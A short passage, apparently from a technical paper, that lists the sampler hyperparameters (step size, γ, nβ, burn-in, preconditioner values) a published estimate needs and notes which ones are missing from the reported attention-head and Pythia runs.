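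A published estimate should include ε, γ, nβ, the batch size, the number of steps and the burn-in. For an adaptive sampler, it should also include the decay rate, the stability constant s and the starting value of v, because these can determine whether the preconditioner has any effect. For the attention head, Hitchcock and Hoogland give the step sizes but not γ, nβ or the chain length. The Pythia settings omit the burn-in and all three preconditioner values, so another group could not reproduce those runs exactly from the paper alone.
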